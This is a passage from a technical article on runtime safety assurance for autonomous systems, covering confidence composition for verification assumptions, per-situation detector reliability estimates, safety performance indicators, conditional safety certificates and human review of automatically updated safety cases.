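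The team modelled the vehicle as a hybrid system and used a verification tool to show that the vehicle meets its requirements under certain assumptions. The network that locates the pipeline was too complex to include, so they assumed a limit on its error instead. The table lists the main assumptions, with invented confidence values.

| Assumption | Needed when no obstacle is detected | Needed when an obstacle is detected | Confidence |
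|---|---|---|---|
| A1: The vehicle's state is one that the verification covered | Yes | Yes | 99% |
| A2: The vehicle responds to commands as modelled | Yes | Yes | 98% |
| A3: The error in the obstacle's distance is within its limit | No | Yes | 95% |
| A4: The errors in the pipeline's distance and direction are within their limits | Yes | Yes | 97% |
| A5: The detector hasn't missed an obstacle | Yes | No | 90% |
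| A6: The detector hasn't reported a non-existent obstacle | No | Yes | 96% |

(The paper's printed formula has A5 and A6 the wrong way round, but its explanation matches this table.)

If the assumptions are independent, the confidence that all the necessary ones hold is the product of their individual confidence values. The product is 85% when no obstacle is detected and 86% when one is. Multiplying all six values would give 77%, so ignoring irrelevant assumptions avoids some needless alarms.

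The result is meant as a lower bound on the probability of a safe mission, since the vehicle may be safe even if an assumption fails. For example, a strong current might violate A2 but push the vehicle away from the obstacle.

Assumptions about the same component are rarely independent. Murky water can make the obstacle detector miss one object, report another that isn't there and misjudge the distance to a third. Even without independence, the probability that at least one assumption fails is no more than the sum of their individual failure probabilities. For the case with no detected obstacle, that sum is 16%, so the combined confidence is at least 84%. It can't exceed 90%, the confidence in the least certain assumption. The range is much wider when confidence is low. If two assumptions each have a 60% probability of holding, multiplying gives 36%, but the true probability that both hold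 could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The individual values also need to be calibrated, meaning an assumption should hold in about 90% of the cases where its monitor reports 90%. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) measures this in three ways. The expected calibration error is the average deviation, the maximum calibration error is the largest deviation in either direction, and the conservative calibration error is the largest overconfidence. Suppose an assumption holds in 80% of the cases where the monitor reports 90%, and in 75% of the cases where it reports 60%. If the monitor reports both values equally often, the expected error is 12.5 percentage points and the maximum error is 15. The conservative error is 10, because it counts only overconfidence, which could hide a danger.

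They compare five ways to combine confidence values, including the product and a weighted average. An average can be misleading when every assumption is necessary. For two assumptions with confidence values of 95% and 10%, the product is 9.5% but the equally weighted average is 52.5%. They prove a limit on overconfidence only for the product.

The earlier paper set out a plan without results, but this one tested the approach on an underwater vehicle and on "mountain car", a standard control problem, both with neural-network controllers. The combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones. The theory behind the approach requires that a violated assumption usually leads to a failure. If assumptions are often violated harmlessly, low confidence is weak evidence of danger.

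### Performance in each situation

A single accuracy figure can be a poor basis for a safety claim if a detector's performance depends on the weather. *CUBICS*, from August 2026, therefore divides the operating conditions into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and keeps a separate estimate for each. It uses subjective logic, a notation that splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, these are

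belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The three add up to 1. To get a single estimate, the method divides the uncertainty equally between success and failure, unless engineers have a reason to favour one.

The evaluation used an object detector and a public set of driving images. It counted each person in the images as a success if the detector found them and a failure otherwise.

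| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure obscures both the poor result in fog and how little data there is. With only 22 people, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 45%, and even that range assumes the cases are independent. Engineers could collect more foggy images or exclude fog at dawn and dusk from the context of the safety argument.

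In a separate test with 5,000 simulated observations and eight situations, where the true situation was always known, the estimates converged to the failure rates set in the simulation. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. With an 80% chance of rain, for example, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

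This division doesn't use the failure as evidence about the weather. Suppose the probability of fog is 20% and the detector fails in 20% of foggy images but only 1% of clear ones. After a failure, the probability of fog is 83%, but the method would assign only 0.2 of the failure to fog. If the weather information were always this vague, the estimates for fog and clear air would both approach the average failure rate of 4.8%. The paper's own test is consistent with this, since the separate estimates became more alike as the share of wrongly labelled evidence increased.

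The results cover one component at a time and come from labelled images. Combining several components, connecting the estimates to runtime monitors and discounting old data are proposals for later work. Until CUBICS discounts old data, its estimate for a detector that deteriorates after years of good results would still mostly reflect those years.

### Performance indicators and the standards

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, introduced safety performance indicators, which attach such measurements to an argument. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain that each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold and belongs to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement violates the threshold, the claim is in doubt. Lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, count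 harm or failures that have already happened. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give an earlier warning. For A1 in the braking argument, a leading indicator could be the share of hard stops in which the deceleration stayed below 6 m/s².

Herd and Heinemann use leading indicators to update confidence in a claim during operation. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During operation, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the network misses in each image and records a violation if that share is too high.

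If violations were simply added to the original counts, five in the next ten images would lower the estimate only from 95.6% to 95.4%. Herd and Heinemann therefore depart from the usual Bayesian update. Periods without violations gradually raise confidence in the claim, but a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. This makes the argument respond quickly, but the resulting number is no longer an ordinary statistical estimate.

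The demonstration used the CARLA simulator, which supplied the true positions of the cones. On a real road, the monitor would need another way to find out which cones the network had missed. A lidar could provide this, but any disagreement between the lidar and the network would first need to be diagnosed.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, so engineers who apply it choose different things to monitor. They look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a working function performs badly. *CUBICS* describes scenario-based testing as a common way to find them. Fog at dawn is a possible triggering condition, and the car could monitor for it even when it can't tell whether a particular detection is wrong.

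Nuclear regulators in Canada, the UK and the US have jointly published principles for AI. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), these principles call for assurance throughout a system's life, including verification during design, monitoring during operation and control of later changes.

### Regenerating the argument after a change

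In November 2025, Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed a framework for all three stages, but they have built only the design stage. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation exceeds one threshold and halts when radiation exceeds a higher one. They used one model checker to verify the robot's control logic and another, PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden zone.

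Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties to check, a plugin runs PRISM and generates a new GSN argument, with a goal for each property and the PRISM result as its evidence. This avoids copying errors and outdated results. However, engineers still link the other model checker's results by hand, and someone who changed only a probability in the model would apparently have to save the properties file again to update the argument.

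In the proposed operating stage, engineers would label each goal that depends on a monitored assumption and could set a minimum confidence, such as 95%. If the assumption failed or confidence fell below the minimum, the software would mark the goal as "reopened" and attach the monitor's log. After a software update, it would sort goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would plan new evidence according to its cost and importance to safety.

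The case study includes no monitor that reopens a goal and no learned component. Engineers added the labels by hand after the plugin generated the argument. The work shows that software can keep design evidence and an argument consistent with each other, which would be useful even without the later stages. It does not show that an argument can stay up to date with a system in operation.

### Certificates and goals evaluated during operation

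Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, leave less to decide during operation. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* describes them as models that use true-or-false logic to link the guarantees a system offers to its demands on other systems and the environment. Engineers certify these links in advance. Schneider explains that the systems check during operation whether the demands are met, since a failed sensor, a different partner system or a slippery road may change this.

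A certificate for the braking car could guarantee safe operation at up to 15 m/s if the brakes are guaranteed to decelerate the car by at least 6 m/s², and at up to 11 m/s if the guaranteed deceleration is only 3 m/s². Engineers would have approved both guarantees in advance, so the car would never have to construct a new argument. If the brakes could deliver only 2 m/s², the certificate would offer no guarantee, but the formula would still give a safe speed.

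Langford's *MoDALAS* applies a similar idea to learned components. The software monitors a goal model, which breaks a system's objectives into smaller ones, and evaluates whether the learned components can be expected to meet them. The aim is to use these components only in conditions comparable to those engineers validated at design time.

### If the model is wrong

If the monitor and the assurance argument use the same model, an error in that model can make both fail together, and their agreement will look like evidence that both are correct.

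For example, because the model has no slope term, it calculates a stopping distance of 26.25 m on a 10% descent, where the car needs 30 m. With a gap of 28 m, the monitor reports that the constraint is satisfied, and the assurance argument supports the false claim that the car can stop in time. If the obstacle is stationary, the car will hit it at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). Until then, every "satisfied" verdict looks like further evidence for the argument.

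Ruchkin and colleagues object similarly to monitors that predict future behaviour, because these monitors often rely on the models that engineers are trying to validate. They respond by monitoring the model's assumptions as well. A monitor for A2 compares the vehicle's actual response to commands with the vehicle model's predictions, rather than using the model to judge whether the vehicle is safe, so it can detect a wrong model.

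This would help the braking car if it had braked earlier on the same descent. The monitor would have measured 5 m/s² and reported that A1 was false. It would have diagnosed a brake fault instead of identifying the slope as the cause, but the car would still have slowed down or kept a longer gap. If the car hadn't braked on the descent, the monitor would have had no measurement to compare.

The reply is weaker for learned perception. Jha and colleagues distinguish perception from action, and a monitor that takes the distance to an obstacle from the system's own model of its surroundings can address only the actions. If the camera, lidar and radar all miss the obstacle, the monitor has no residual, and no assumption appears to fail.

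Another possible reply uses the "safety-relevant" model in Ruchkin and colleagues' later paper. A model is safety-relevant if real behaviour it doesn't cover is unlikely to be safe. A departure from such a model is a useful warning, but the condition mainly limits false alarms. It doesn't ensure that a monitor will notice the departure, and engineers need data from the real system to show that the condition holds.

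Sharing a model is therefore reasonable for calculating a required gap or a safe speed, but the argument also needs evidence that doesn't depend on that model. For the braking car, that evidence could be the distance left after every real stop. If the car regularly stops 4 m closer to obstacles than the formula predicts, the formula is wrong, whatever the monitor's verdicts were. Accident reports can also reveal missing hazards, but only after harm has occurred.

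### Updates without human review

If software can change the argument in a safety case, the changes may also miss the review that makes a safety case worth having. Reviewers might approve the version at release and never see the one that applies when an accident happens.

ENTRUST limits this risk because people review the structure of the argument and the method for producing evidence, and the software only fills in placeholders. Calinescu and colleagues also suggest that operators could use the new argument to approve major changes before they take effect. They cite UK rules that allow self-adaptation in some functions of unmanned aircraft up to 20 kg, as long as the aircraft stays within the operator's sight.

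Approving each change isn't always practical. The underwater vehicle has 2 s to choose a configuration, which is too little time for anyone to review an argument. Storing every version lets auditors investigate later, but if 1,000 vehicles each produced one new version per day, the auditors would have 1,000 to read daily. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists such evidence overload among the obstacles to safety cases that update themselves, along with the effort of recalculating arguments and the lack of common standards.

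Abeywickrama and colleagues propose automating low-impact changes and keeping people in charge of high-stakes ones. For the braking car, the division could depend on whether a change lowers or raises the speed limit. Software could lower the limit from 15 to 11 m/s as soon as the brakes seem weak, because a mistake would usually only delay the car. Raising it again would require a brake test and a mechanic's approval, because a mistake could cause a collision. Without such a rule, a method that raises confidence whenever no violations occur could restore the higher limit after a long drive in which the car hardly braked.

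Changes to the model's structure need review because a placeholder for the value of *a* can't represent their effects. If an engineer adds a term for slope, the old track tests may no longer support the claim, the cut sets may change, and the monitor needs a new sensor.
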